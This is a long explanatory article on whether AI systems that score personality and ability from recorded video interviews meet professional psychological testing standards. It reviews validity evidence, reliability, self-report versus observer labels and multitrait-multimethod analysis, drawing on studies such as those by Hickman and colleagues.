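# Can AI Inference of Personality and Ability from Video and Speech Meet Psychological Testing Standards?

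## What the systems do and what testing standards ask of a score

Automated interview scoring uses software to estimate a person's personality, job-related skills or mental ability from a recording of that person talking. It is mainly used in hiring. An applicant reads a question on the screen and records an answer with no interviewer present, a format that researchers call the asynchronous video interview (AVI). The software then scores the recording for qualities such as conscientiousness or teamwork, and the employer uses the scores to decide whom to see next.

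Psychologists have measured personality and ability for about a century, using questionnaires, ability tests and trained interviewers, and have worked out what evidence a score needs before anyone should rely on it. Whether scores from video and speech have that evidence matters in practice to the people who receive them. *Humanless Resources*, Privacy International's July 2026 investigation of recruitment software, argues that applicants cannot see how an algorithm weighs their experience and may have no real way to appeal a rejection. It also argues that recruiters get little insight into where a score comes from. Employers never see how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so errors tend to go unreported and uncorrected.

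### From a recording to a decision

In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) describe a complete scoring system they built for research. It is a good guide to how such systems generally work, though commercial products differ in their details.

Candidates first record answers to the same set questions, often ones like "tell me about a time when you disagreed with a colleague." The questions determine which behaviour the software can analyse. A question about a disagreement gives people much more opportunity to show how agreeable they are than a question about spreadsheets does. Some vendors let employers ask questions that were not in the model's training data.

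A speech-recognition program then produces a transcript. Its mistakes affect every later step, because a misheard word is treated as one the applicant said.

Other programs reduce the transcript, the sound and the picture to features, meaning numbers that describe behaviour. Hickman and colleagues used three groups of them:

- Words: the length of the answer, the share of words longer than six letters, the frequency of single words and two-word phrases, and counts from the 70 dictionaries of LIWC, a program that tallies words by category (words about family, say, or words of assent).
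- Voice: pitch, loudness, the length of voiced and unvoiced stretches, and finer properties such as jitter, which is the small irregularity in pitch from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. An audio tool called openSMILE extracts these.
- Face: the position of the head and the strength of 19 "action units", the individual muscle movements, such as a raised inner brow, into which researchers break down an expression. The tool here is OpenFace, and the team summarised its readings by their average, their spread and the shape of their distribution.

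A model then converts this row of numbers into a score. To build the model, researchers need people who already have scores, called labels. The labels come either from the people's own answers to a personality questionnaire or from raters who watched the recordings, and this choice greatly affects what the software measures. Training then adjusts the model's weights to bring its output as close as possible to the labels.

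A toy version might look like this, with every feature in standard deviations from the average applicant:

extraversion = 3.0 + 0.3 × speaking rate + 0.2 × smiling − 0.1 × pausing

Someone who speaks one standard deviation faster than average, smiles an average amount and pauses one standard deviation less than average gets a score of 3.0 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 3.4. Real models have far more features and often combine them in more complicated ways, but the principle is the same. Nobody specifies which behaviours express extraversion. The procedure gives a weight to any feature that tracks the labels, whether or not it makes psychological sense. Psychologists call this empirical keying and were using it on questionnaire items long before machine learning.

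Given hundreds of features and a few hundred people, some features will correlate with the labels by chance, and a model that relies on them will predict well for the people it was trained on and poorly for anyone else. The standard remedy is cross-validation. Researchers split the sample into, say, ten parts, train the model on nine, score the people in the tenth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. Hickman and colleagues used a nested version, in which a second round of splitting inside the training portion chooses the model's settings, so that the test portion influences neither the training nor the settings. Even this shows only that the model works for new people from the same sample answering the same questions.

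Some newer products give the transcript to a general-purpose language model with instructions to rate it, instead of using hand-picked features. The recruitment company Talenteria, which sells AI-run video interviews, advertises that it uses ChatGPT for initial screening and assessment, but Privacy International could not determine how much of the product depends on ChatGPT.

In the last step, the employer may rank applicants by score, reject everyone below a cut-off, or give the scores to a recruiter who may or may not watch the recordings. Depending on how the employer uses it, the same score can do an applicant almost no harm or decide the outcome.

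It is hard to say how common these systems are. Hickman and colleagues named HireVue, MyInterview and Yobs as vendors that assessed personality from video, and cited a count of more than a million automated video interviews conducted by one vendor by mid-2019. Privacy International repeats an estimate that 90% of employers use some automated system to rank or filter applicants, but that figure includes simple CV filters, so it gives little idea of how many employers score video.

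### Traits, competencies and abilities

These attributes are constructs, which people infer from behaviour because they cannot observe them directly. A trait is a relatively stable tendency in how a person acts, feels and thinks. An ability is what a person can do when trying their best, and tests of ability usually have right and wrong answers. Competencies, which many employers ask for, are broader clusters of job-related skill and behaviour, such as teamwork.

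Most research on automated scoring uses the Big Five, a description of personality along five dimensions:

- extraversion
- agreeableness
- conscientiousness
- emotional stability (many authors use its opposite, neuroticism)
- openness to experience

The main alternative to the Big Five is HEXACO, which has six traits. It adds honesty-humility, the tendency to be sincere and fair and to avoid exploiting others. It also draws some boundaries between traits differently. For example, a quick temper counts as low agreeableness in HEXACO but as low emotional stability in the Big Five. Agreeableness scores from the two models therefore shouldn't match perfectly, even if both are accurate.

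Scoring any of these from video assumes, as Hickman and colleagues state openly, that each person has a true standing on each trait and that this standing affects how they behave in an interview. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) adds in its summary of their study that people with the same trait must express it in roughly similar ways. That is plausible for extraversion, which is easy to see and hear, but less obvious for conscientiousness, since a careful and dependable person can give a rambling answer.

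### The professional standards

In the United States and many other countries, psychological measures are usually judged against *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The American Educational Research Association (AERA) has published the book since 1966 together with the American Psychological Association (APA) and an association of testing specialists, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The current edition dates from 2014. According to their *History of the Standards*, the earliest forerunner appeared in 1954, and the aims of the 2014 revision included covering workplace tests and technology in testing more fully.

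A new edition of the *Standards* is being prepared. AERA announced the committee in charge of it in June 2024 (*Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*). The program of NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a joint session on the foundations of the new text on 10 April. At the last of three such sessions, AERA and NCME invited comments on proposed changes to the applied chapters, including the one on workplace testing. In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, Zahner, Steedle and colleagues list machine learning and automation among the topics that responding members asked the committee to address.

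The second document, SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), is specific to hiring. A committee revised this fifth edition to align with the 2014 Standards, and the APA adopted it as its official statement on employee selection. Both documents are professional guidance, not statutes.

The 2014 Standards cover this kind of software because they define a test broadly, as a set of tasks that elicits a sample of someone's behaviour, together with a procedure for scoring it. A video interview with a scoring model fits that definition. SIOP (2024) takes the same view of AI-based assessments and sets out five minimum criteria for their use in hiring and promotion. Two of these, both familiar to people who build questionnaires, are that scores should be consistent when a person retakes the assessment and that developers should document every step of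 development and scoring so that others can audit it.

### Validity belongs to a use of scores

The Standards define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. The 2014 edition calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. A conscientiousness score from a video might be good enough for comparing the averages of large groups but not nearly good enough for rejecting an individual applicant. Using it for both purposes requires evidence for each.

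In practice, this means spelling out what has to be true. Suppose a vendor gives an applicant 62 out of 100 for conscientiousness, and the employer rejects everyone below 65. That rejection depends on several claims:

- The number reflects conscientiousness and not, for instance, fluency.
- She would have got about the same number had she recorded her answers a week later.
- Her lighting and her accent did not pull it down.
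- Conscientiousness matters in this job.
- People who score above 65 do the job better than people who score below.
- A 62 means the same thing whether the applicant is a man or a woman, a native speaker or not.

Strong evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. The Standards name two basic ways a score can fail to measure the intended attribute. Construct underrepresentation means that the score leaves out important parts of the attribute, as when a conscientiousness score reflects tidy speech but not whether someone keeps promises. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the score is affected by something other than the attribute, such as the lighting in a video.

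The Standards do not demand every kind of evidence in every case. A vendor who makes only the fifth claim, that scores predict performance, doesn't have to prove that the software measures a trait such as extraversion. But the committee also holds that a strong link between scores and performance is ordinarily not enough to justify an employment test. Someone still has to check whether the measure of performance is itself any good, whether the procedure suits the full range of applicants, and whether the evidence holds up across groups. A vendor who puts the word "conscientiousness" on a report has also made the first claim and needs evidence for it.

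The developer has to supply evidence and a rationale for the uses it intends, and the employer has to judge whether that evidence fits its own jobs and applicants. The committee sets no pass mark. It leaves professionals to judge where the weight of the evidence lies, and it expects the amount and quality of evidence to depend on the stakes.

### Five sources of evidence

The Standards sort validity evidence by where it comes from.

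Evidence from test content concerns whether the questions and scoring cover the attribute being measured. For a teamwork score, people who know the job can check whether the interview questions call for examples of teamwork and whether the wording is harder than the job requires.

Evidence from response processes concerns how an answer becomes a score. When human judges mark essays for the quality of the argument, someone should check that handwriting isn't affecting the marks. Software can be checked in a similar way by scoring the same video answer twice, once with the picture darkened. If a leadership score changes, it depends partly on something other than leadership.

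Evidence from internal structure concerns whether the parts of a test relate to each other as the theory predicts. If an interview has four questions meant to bring out conscientiousness, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the other three.

Most of the research has examined another kind of evidence, the relations between scores and other variables. An extraversion score from video should agree fairly closely with another good measure of extraversion (convergent evidence) and much less closely with a vocabulary test (discriminant evidence). This kind of evidence also includes how scores relate to a later outcome such as job performance, which the Standards call a criterion.

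The fifth source is the consequences of testing, and it is the easiest to misread. Suppose non-native speakers pass an automated interview at a lower rate than native speakers. If this happens because the speech recogniser garbles their answers, the gap reflects a flaw in the scores. If the groups differ in a skill that the job needs, the gap is not evidence that the scores are wrong, though it may still be a good reason to reconsider the procedure. Judging validity therefore takes further work to find the cause of the gap.

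### Correlation, variance explained and Cohen's d

Studies in this field report most of their results in three statistics.

A correlation, written *r*, describes how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (a perfect negative linear relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect positive one). For example, suppose software scores five applicants 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a human observer rates them 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. Both sets average 3. Multiplying each applicant's difference from the average on one measure by the difference on the other, then adding the products, gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. Each set's squared differences add up to 10, so the correlation is 8 divided by the square root of 10 × 10, or 0.80. The software and the observer rank the applicants in the same order, except that the first and second are swapped, as are the third and fourth.

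Variance explained is the square of the correlation. It is the share of the variation between people on one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.80 explains 64% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.30 explains 9%. A correlation of 0.30 is weak for predicting how a single applicant will do. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the top half on the score has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on the outcome, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. An employer who hires thousands of people can still benefit from that difference.

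Computer scientists often report a quantity they also call R² but calculate from the size of the prediction errors, and it can fall below zero. Suppose the true ratings are 2, 3 and 4 and the model predicts 4, 5 and 6. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the squared errors add up to 12 and the ratings' squared distances from their own average add up to 2, so this R² is 1 − 12/2 = −5. Hickman and colleagues warn that some published figures for video scoring are of this kind and don't convert into correlations.

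Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. If one group averages 3.6, another averages 3.4, and the standard deviation in both is 0.5, then *d* is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The two distributions overlap heavily, but a strict cut-off magnifies the gap. If scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is 3.9, about 27% of the first group pass and about 16% of the second.

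### Reliability

Reliability is the consistency of scores when the same person repeats the procedure. Researchers usually express it as a correlation too, for example between the same people's scores on two occasions. An employer needs to know whether new answers from the same person would lead to the same result. Running the software twice on one video file doesn't test this, because identical scores would show only that the program is deterministic. The Standards call for more precision when a decision is hard to reverse, and rejecting an applicant is usually final.

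A score needs some reliability to be valid for any use. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and an outcome cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, except by chance. If the software's interview score has a reliability of 0.50 and a supervisor's rating of performance has a reliability of 0.60, the correlation between them can be at most the square root of 0.30, or about 0.55.

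High reliability does not guarantee validity. A program that rated conscientiousness by the brightness of the picture would give most people almost the same score twice, because they would record both times from the same desk under the same lamp.

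## What is measured: the trait, the self-description or the impression

A number on an applicant's report, say 62 for conscientiousness, could describe any of three things:

- how careful and dependable she is, over months and across situations (the trait)
- how careful and dependable she says she is on a questionnaire (her self-description)
- how careful and dependable she seems to someone watching her answers (the impression she makes)

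A person's trait, self-description and impression on others can differ. An accountant might never miss a deadline, think of herself as disorganised because her standards are so high, and ramble on camera. Her conscientiousness would be high, her questionnaire score middling, and her ratings from people who watch her interview low. The psychologist Robert Hogan called a person's view of themselves their identity and other people's view of them their reputation, and researchers on automated interviews have adopted both terms.

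Nobody can observe a trait directly, so a model has to learn from self-reports or observer reports. A model that matched these labels perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. If raters believe that fast talkers are outgoing, the model will give speaking rate a positive weight whether or not the belief is true.

"Accuracy" in this literature nearly always means agreement with the label. Cross-validation tests the model on new people, but their scores come from the same questionnaire or the same raters as the training scores. If all the labels share an error, a model that reproduces it is counted as correct.

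### How one person judges another's traits

In 1995 the personality psychologist David Funder proposed the Realistic Accuracy Model to explain how anyone manages to judge another person's traits correctly. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, used the model to organise a review of 263 samples, covering about 44,000 people whom someone else had rated. Accurate judgment needs four things, and it fails if any one of them is missing. For conscientiousness in a recorded interview they would look like this:

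- Relevance. The situation has to bring out behaviour that expresses the trait. "Tell us about yourself" may bring out very little that bears on conscientiousness.
- Availability. The behaviour has to happen where the judge can see or hear it. An applicant who checks her figures twice does so at her desk, off camera.
- Detection. The judge has to notice it. A tired rater may miss a remark about planning, and so may software if the transcript garbles the sentence.
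- Utilisation. The judge has to interpret it correctly. Someone who takes a polished vocabulary as a sign of diligence fails at this point.

Hickman and colleagues suggest thinking of the software as a special kind of rater. The interview questions and the camera determine the relevance and availability of cues. The feature-extraction programs detect the cues, and the model's weights determine how they are interpreted. Because the weights are learned from the labels, if human raters supplied the labels and misread a cue, the model learns the same misreading.

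Extraversion is easier to judge than emotional stability or openness because it shows in how people talk and move, whereas the other two are largely matters of what people feel and think. Agreeableness is also hard to judge. People may hide signs of being disagreeable to avoid disapproval, but Connelly and Ones found that the difficulty lay more with the judges, whose ratings seemed to depend on how much they personally liked the person.

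The psychologist Simine Vazire's self-other knowledge asymmetry model compares what people know about themselves with what others know about them. As Hickman and colleagues explain it, a person knows her own worries and daydreams, but observers can see her facial expressions and she can't. Self-reports should therefore be the better source for emotional stability, while observers should do well on extraversion, which is easy to see. Observers may do better than self-reports on flattering traits such as conscientiousness, because people have a motive to think well of themselves.

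If this is right, no single kind of label is best for all five traits. Hickman and colleagues suggest that an employer could use a model trained on interviewers' ratings to score the visible traits from video, and a questionnaire to measure the less visible ones.

### The same recordings with two kinds of label

Hickman and colleagues trained models on both kinds of label, using the same mock interviews. They collected three samples, with 1,073 usable recordings in all. The first sample came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and the other two were undergraduates who took part for course credit.

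| Sample | Recordings | Self-reports | What people talked about | Who rated them | Agreement, self-report models | Agreement, interviewer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 324 | 170 | A personal story, or a dream job and a setback | 3 doctoral students | .06 | .41 |
| 2 | 432 | 382 | Themselves, leadership, teamwork | 4 to 7 undergraduate assistants | .11 | .42 |
| 3 | 317 | 289 | Five questions, one for each Big Five trait | 4 undergraduate assistants | .19 | .38 |

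The self-reports came from questionnaires of 50 or 60 items. The "interviewers" never met the interviewees. After one to two hours of training in what the traits mean, they practised on some examples, watched the recordings and filled in a ten-item personality scale for each person. The team averaged their ratings.

The team trained 30 models, one for each combination of two kinds of label, five traits and three samples. Each was an elastic net, a form of linear regression that pulls the weights towards zero and drops many features, which helps when there are too many features for a sample of a few hundred people. The team tested every model with the nested cross-validation described earlier, correlating its scores with the labels of people who were not in its training data. The average correlation was .12 for the self-report models and .40 for the interviewer models. The gap was wider for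 conscientiousness, with correlations of .01 and .42.

The self-report models had less data, but that does not explain the gap. In the first sample they had only about half as much, yet in the second the numbers were close (382 against 432) and the gap was just as large. The self-reports were not a noisier target either. Their internal consistency averaged between .82 and .89 in the three samples, while the reliability of the pooled interviewer ratings averaged between .60 and .72. The most likely explanation is that the interviewers based their ratings on the recording, which the software also processes, while the interviewees described themselves from a lifetime of experience, almost none of which is in the recording.

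The two sets of labels also had little to do with each other. The correlation between a person's self-report and the interviewers' rating of the same trait averaged:

- .33 for extraversion
- .30 for agreeableness
- .20 for emotional stability
- .15 for openness
- .09 for conscientiousness

A correlation of .09 means that interviewers' ratings of conscientiousness explain less than 1% of the variance in self-ratings. Correcting for measurement error, by dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, raises the correlation only to about .12. So a model that reproduced the interviewers' ratings perfectly would predict almost nothing about how these people described themselves. If one vendor trained its model on questionnaires and another on raters' judgments, both could sell a "conscientiousness" score and rank the same applicants in nearly unrelated orders.

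Koutsoumpis, Ghassemi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond traditional interviews*, found a difference in the same direction using a more focused interview. They asked 710 people eight questions designed to bring out only extraversion and conscientiousness, and trained models on their words, facial expressions and voices. On average, the models explained 32% of the variance in observer reports and 12% in self-reports.

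The figure .12 appears in both studies but means different things. In Hickman's study it is a correlation, equivalent to about 1.4% of the variance, while in Koutsoumpis's it is a share of variance, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly .35. So the recordings do hold some information about how people see themselves, at least when the questions are aimed at the trait. Koutsoumpis and colleagues also found that their models explained more variance when people answered questions relevant to the trait than when they answered irrelevant ones, as expected from the relevance step in Funder's model. In both studies, the observer's view was much easier to predict than how people saw themselves.

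The same models did best of all, at 44% of the variance, on ratings of how well people had performed in the interview.

### Internet clips and designed interviews

Much of the computer science in this area developed around data made for a different purpose. The ChaLearn First Impressions dataset, released for a 2016 contest, contains 10,000 clips of about 15 seconds each, cut from YouTube videos. The speakers weren't being interviewed and could be talking about anything. Crowd workers without training in personality assessment labeled the clips using a single pair of adjectives for each trait, such as "friendly" and "reserved" for extraversion. A later version added a score for whether the person seemed worth inviting to a job interview.

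These labels record apparent personality, the character that strangers attribute to someone after a glance. This is a legitimate thing to study because first impressions affect people's lives, and the organisers themselves used the word "apparent". But citing the results as evidence that software can detect personality is a mistake.

In the figures that Hickman and colleagues list from earlier work, models trained on the clips reached an R² of between .34 (agreeableness) and .54 (conscientiousness), which is impressive at face value. The previous section's warning about computer scientists' error-based R² doesn't weaken these figures, because that statistic can't exceed the squared correlation. But the models did best on conscientiousness, the trait on which Hickman's interviewers and interviewees agreed least. Strangers seem to form a consistent idea within 15 seconds of who looks conscientious,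 and software seems able to learn it, but that is little evidence of who actually behaves conscientiously.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *AVI-Personality*, built a dataset meant to fix these problems. They went online to recruit 793 native English speakers living in the United States for a simulated application to a management traineeship. After they removed incomplete records, corrupted audio and participants who hadn't followed the instructions, 646 people remained, each with six recorded answers (3,876 videos). Participants had one attempt at each answer. They also took a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire and a test of cognitive ability.

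The questions were based on trait activation theory, which holds that a trait shows in situations that call for it. Two were generic, such as one about strengths and weaknesses. The other four targeted honesty-humility, extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, one trait each. Twelve raters, trained for nine hours, scored the answers on scales that describe the behaviour at each level, and at least three personality psychologists rated every participant. Separately, professional recruiters rated four competencies and overall interview performance.

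On the targeted questions, self-reports and observer reports agreed better than Hickman's had for extraversion and conscientiousness, but slightly less well for agreeableness:

| Trait | Correlation between self-report and observer report |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | .42 |
| Conscientiousness | .41 |
| Agreeableness | .25 |
| Honesty-humility | .22 |

Zhang and colleagues take this as support for the ratings' construct validity, and it probably is some support. But some of the increase in agreement for conscientiousness, from .09 to .41, may come from both measures drawing on the same claim by the same person. The question in AVI-Personality asked people to think of times when their work or workspace was disorganised, and then "How typical is that of you?", which is close to a questionnaire item read aloud. A rater who hears "not typical at all, I'm very tidy" and gives a high score is recording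 a self-description, which an applicant who wanted the job could give whether or not it was true. Hickman's third sample also had a question aimed at conscientiousness, but it asked people to describe a long-term project they had managed, and the agreement there was only .15.

For their benchmark of existing models, Zhang and colleagues used the observer ratings as the correct answers because the software has access only to outward expression. This makes sense as engineering, since a model can only learn what is in its input. It also means that a model that does well on the benchmark predicts how trained psychologists would rate the recording.

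### Impression or personality?

Critics can go further and argue that a score trained on viewers' ratings measures impressions and should not be called a personality trait. Evidence on strangers gives this argument considerable support. Connelly and Ones compared how well strangers' ratings of a person agreed with each other and with the person's own ratings. The table gives the average single-rater correlations for strangers and for raters who knew the person better.

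| Trait | Stranger with another stranger | Stranger with the person | Work colleague with the person | Friend with the person | Family member with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .40 | .22 | .24 | .40 | .48 |
| Agreeableness | .27 | .09 | .23 | .29 | .37 |
| Conscientiousness | .28 | .13 | .18 | .38 | .42 |
| Emotional stability | .23 | .08 | .14 | .33 | .43 |
| Openness | .30 | .12 | .20 | .37 | .43 |

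On every trait, strangers agreed with each other more than with the person they were judging. They evidently share some basis for judgment that the person doesn't, and Connelly and Ones think stereotypes are part of it.

Adding raters would not solve this, because averaging cancels their individual quirks but leaves whatever they share, including mistakes. Connelly and Ones estimated how strongly observers' ratings would correlate with self-ratings if the observers' quirks and the instability of the self-ratings were removed, which is roughly what a very large panel would achieve. For conscientiousness, the estimate was .85 for family members and only .34 for strangers.

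Better recordings may not bring strangers' impressions closer to a person's self-description. Strangers who had both sound and picture agreed with each other more than strangers who had only a silent video or a written text, but agreement with the person's self-description hardly differed between kinds of material. Connelly and Ones caution that enthusiasm for studies of brief observation does not prove that a casual observer can see deep into someone's personality.

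Interview raters are also strangers, but they watch several minutes of relevant answers and developers pool their ratings. This probably explains why agreement in Hickman's samples and in AVI-Personality was mostly higher than in the table's second column. Hickman and colleagues accept that the problem could affect their own results. Their interviewer models kept working on interviews with different questions, but the researchers note that this consistency might come from stereotypes based on appearance and from shared habits of reading cues. They add that some apparent rater error may be accurate. For instance, raters who like a person tend to give good marks on everything, but good qualities may really go together to some extent.

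The obvious weakness in the critics' case is that it treats the self-report as the truth. People flatter themselves, and some don't know themselves well. When a self-report and an observer disagree, the observer may be right. Deciding between them takes independent evidence, and for employers the natural choice is job performance.

In *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*, Oh, Wang and Mount (2011) pooled studies that related observer ratings of the Big Five to overall job performance. Observer ratings of all five traits predicted performance, and did so better than self-reports had. Adding observer ratings to self-reports improved the prediction, but adding self-reports to observer ratings did not meaningfully improve it.

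Connelly and Ones reached similar conclusions from six or seven samples per trait, each set covering about 1,100 to 1,200 people. The correlations below allow for error in the performance ratings. The self-report figures come from a much larger earlier analysis, which also adjusted for the narrow range of people who get hired, so the comparison slightly favours self-report.

| Trait | One observer's rating and job performance | Self-report and job performance |
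|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .29 | .20 |
| Openness | .22 | .04 |
| Emotional stability | .17 | .11 |
| Agreeableness | .17 | .11 |
| Extraversion | .11 | .11 |

They left out cases where the same supervisor had rated both the personality and the performance, which would have inflated the result.

Reputation predicts how people do at work, which gives defenders of automated scoring a decent argument. Colleagues agreed with people's self-ratings of conscientiousness hardly more than strangers did (.18 against .13 in the earlier table), yet colleagues' ratings predicted work performance better than the self-ratings did. Low agreement with self-reports therefore doesn't prove that an observer is wrong. If observer ratings are good, software that imitates them should share some of their strengths.

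The argument depends on who the observers were. The University of Iowa (2013), where Mount was a professor, described the raters in the 15 studies behind the Oh analysis as friends, co-workers or other acquaintances who knew the employee well enough to assess their personality. The raters in the job-performance studies that Connelly and Ones pooled were generally work colleagues. Across their whole database, colleagues had typically known the person for about two and a half years. The people who rated Hickman's interviews had watched each person for an average of three to seven and a half minutes.

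This matters because Funder's first two steps require relevant behaviour to be available to the judge. A colleague has seen the person miss a deadline or stay late to fix somebody else's mistake, while someone watching a recording has only seen the person talk about such things. The colleague's advantage in predicting performance may come entirely from evidence that the recording lacks.

*A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality* reports on 291 raters of 97 people, and finds that observers' ratings predicted better than self-ratings even when the observers knew the person only outside work. So observers don't need to have watched someone on the job, and may simply see people more clearly than people see themselves. That is better news for the defenders, but these observers were acquaintances too, so the study doesn't show whether the same holds for an observer who has only a clip.

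The Connelly and Ones review comes closest to a test with near-strangers in its results on grades. Observer ratings of extraversion correlated .35 with academic achievement, while self-reports had almost no relation to it. Correlations were strongest when the rater was a school principal, referee or interviewer. Friends' and classmates' ratings predicted much less, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Connelly and Ones suspect that students who are lively and assertive with a principal or interviewer are showing ambition, so the "extraversion" ratings partly measured conscientiousness. If so, the results would be evidence under the Standards for the claim that the scores predict an outcome, but against the claim that they measure extraversion.

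In AVI-Personality, observer ratings of personality explained between 17.7% and 27.1% of the variance in recruiters' ratings of competencies and interview performance, compared with 2.7% to 11.0% for self-reports. Zhang and colleagues describe this as stronger predictive validity. But the recruiters had watched the same interviews as the personality raters, so we would expect their ratings to agree. The study did not measure the participants' job performance.

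For most traits, the present evidence supports treating a score trained on viewers' ratings only as an estimate of how conscientious or agreeable, for example, a person seems in a recording. Extraversion is the most likely exception, because strangers' ratings of it agree best with the person's own and because it largely consists of behaviour that a camera records. A stronger claim for the other traits would require evidence that strangers' ratings of interviews, or scores that imitate them, predict something beyond other viewers' opinions.

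Developers could instead train the model on ratings from people who know the interviewee well, which would bring the label closer to the trait. The model would probably still have the same difficulty as with self-reports, because most of what a close friend knows about someone isn't in the recording. Developers could also skip personality and train on supervisors' later ratings of job performance. Hickman and colleagues think this might make a score harder to fake, but they warn that the model would inherit any bias in those ratings and could repeat past discrimination. The score also couldn't be named after a trait, because it would predict a supervisor's rating.

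## Agreement with the right measures and separation from the wrong ones

Convergent evidence means little without discriminant evidence. Suppose a vendor's conscientiousness score correlates .50 with trained raters' judgments of conscientiousness and also .50 with their judgments of extraversion. The score evidently reflects something that influences both judgments, perhaps how fluently the applicant talks, so "conscientiousness" is the wrong name for it.

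In 1920, E. L. Thorndike objected that a correlation of .63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices was unreasonably high. He suspected a halo effect, in which a rater who admires someone rates them higher on everything. But he was relying only on common sense, and perhaps more intelligent teachers really do have better voices. Campbell and Fiske (1959), who recount this objection in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed testing such suspicions by measuring several traits by several methods in the same people and examining all the correlations together in a table they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

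### A two-trait example

Here is a small invented matrix, in which software and human raters have each scored the same applicants on two traits.

| | Software: extraversion | Software: conscientiousness | Raters: extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: conscientiousness | .50 | | |
| Raters: extraversion | .60 | .15 | |
| Raters: conscientiousness | .25 | .40 | .30 |

The six correlations are of three kinds:

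- same trait, different methods: .60 and .40, which average .50
- different traits, different methods: .25 and .15, which average .20
- different traits, same method: .50 for the software and .30 for the raters, which average .40

Researchers often boil a matrix down to four numbers:

- The convergence index (C1) is the average for the same trait across methods, here .50.
- The first discrimination index (D1) is C1 minus the average for different traits across methods: .50 − .20 = .30. If it were zero, the software's extraversion score would predict the raters' view of conscientiousness as well as it predicted their view of extraversion.
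- The second discrimination index (D2) is C1 minus the average for different traits within one method: .50 − .40 = .10. A negative value would mean that sharing a method makes two scores more alike than sharing a trait does.
- Method variance (MV) is the amount by which different traits look more alike when one method measures both: .40 − .20 = .20.

D1 always equals D2 plus MV, so a matrix can have a healthy D1 and still contain a lot of method variance.

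Averages can hide a failure on a single trait. In the example, the software's conscientiousness score correlates .40 with the raters' conscientiousness score but .50 with the software's own extraversion score. Campbell and Fiske would have counted that as a failure, because they compared the correlations one by one. D2 is higher because it also includes the raters' lower correlation between the two traits (.30). If we use only the software's correlation between the traits, D2 falls to .50 − .50 = 0.

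The result also depends on how different the two methods are. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one scale, where reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods as different as possible. Software that imitates raters and processes the same recordings they watched is well towards the similar end. Its agreement with them is more like agreement between two raters than agreement between an interview and a supervisor's opinion. Overlap between methods inflates C1 because it raises the correlations for right and wrong traits alike, but a matrix is still useful because the gap between those correlations remains informative.

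Statisticians have since built more complex models that try to separate each score into trait, method and error. These models often fail to reach a solution, and as Marsh and colleagues note in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (2026), specialists still don't agree on which version to use. Their proposal keeps Campbell and Fiske's comparisons but applies them to correlations that a statistical model has corrected for measurement error. The main studies of interview scoring use averages of the raw correlations, which partly depend on how reliable each measure is.

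### Convergence by construction

Training a model on human ratings nearly guarantees some agreement with those ratings, provided the recordings contain something the raters used. Training usually compares the model's conscientiousness scores only with the raters' conscientiousness scores, and no step checks them against the extraversion model's scores. Hickman and colleagues say that the algorithms maximise agreement with human ratings "without regard for other psychometric properties".

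Suppose, as an extreme case, that 30% of the variance in raters' marks for each trait comes from a general impression, the same for both traits, and the other 70% is specific to the trait. The raters' marks for the two traits will then correlate .30. Suppose also that the transcript reveals the general impression perfectly and nothing else. Both models will learn to output the general impression, so the "extraversion" and "conscientiousness" scores will be identical. Each model's scores will correlate .55 (the square root of .30) with its own label, a figure a vendor could advertise, but they will also correlate .55 with the other trait's label, so D1 is zero.

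Real systems are not that bad, but they tend in that direction because some features help predict nearly everything. The number of words a person spoke, for instance, had a positive weight in all three of Hickman's extraversion models and all three conscientiousness models. Hickman and colleagues also cite research by Park and others on Facebook posts, in which a language model's scores showed more method variance than the questionnaires used to train it.

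### Two tools that nobody trained on interview ratings

Some early evidence comes from Watson Personality Insights, an off-the-shelf IBM product that estimated the Big Five from text. IBM developed it on the posts and questionnaire answers of Twitter users, and reported an average correlation of .33 between its scores and their self-reports. In *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews*, Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019) tested it on speech, using 177 usable videos of online workers talking for about three minutes about a personal story, a dream or a strong opinion. Watson returned scores for 166 of the transcripts, which the team compared with the speakers' questionnaires and with the pooled ratings of three doctoral students.

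Watson did best on agreeableness, where its scores correlated .17 with self-reports and .20 with the observers' ratings. Its openness scores correlated .18 with self-reports. For extraversion and conscientiousness, no correlation exceeded .07. Its neuroticism scores correlated negatively with both self-reports (−.20) and the observers' ratings (−.41), so people who seemed anxious to the observers tended to get low neuroticism scores. Watson's neuroticism and conscientiousness scores also correlated .70 with each other, whereas the same two traits correlated −.51 in the speakers' questionnaires.

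The published summary gives C1 as .15, D1 as .07, D2 as −.13 and MV as .20, averaged over all three pairs of methods. Even the .15 overstates Watson's agreement with the other methods, because it averages the sizes of the correlations and ignores their signs, so the negative correlation for neuroticism counts as agreement. With the signs kept, Watson's average correlation is about .05 with self-reports and −.01 with the observers.

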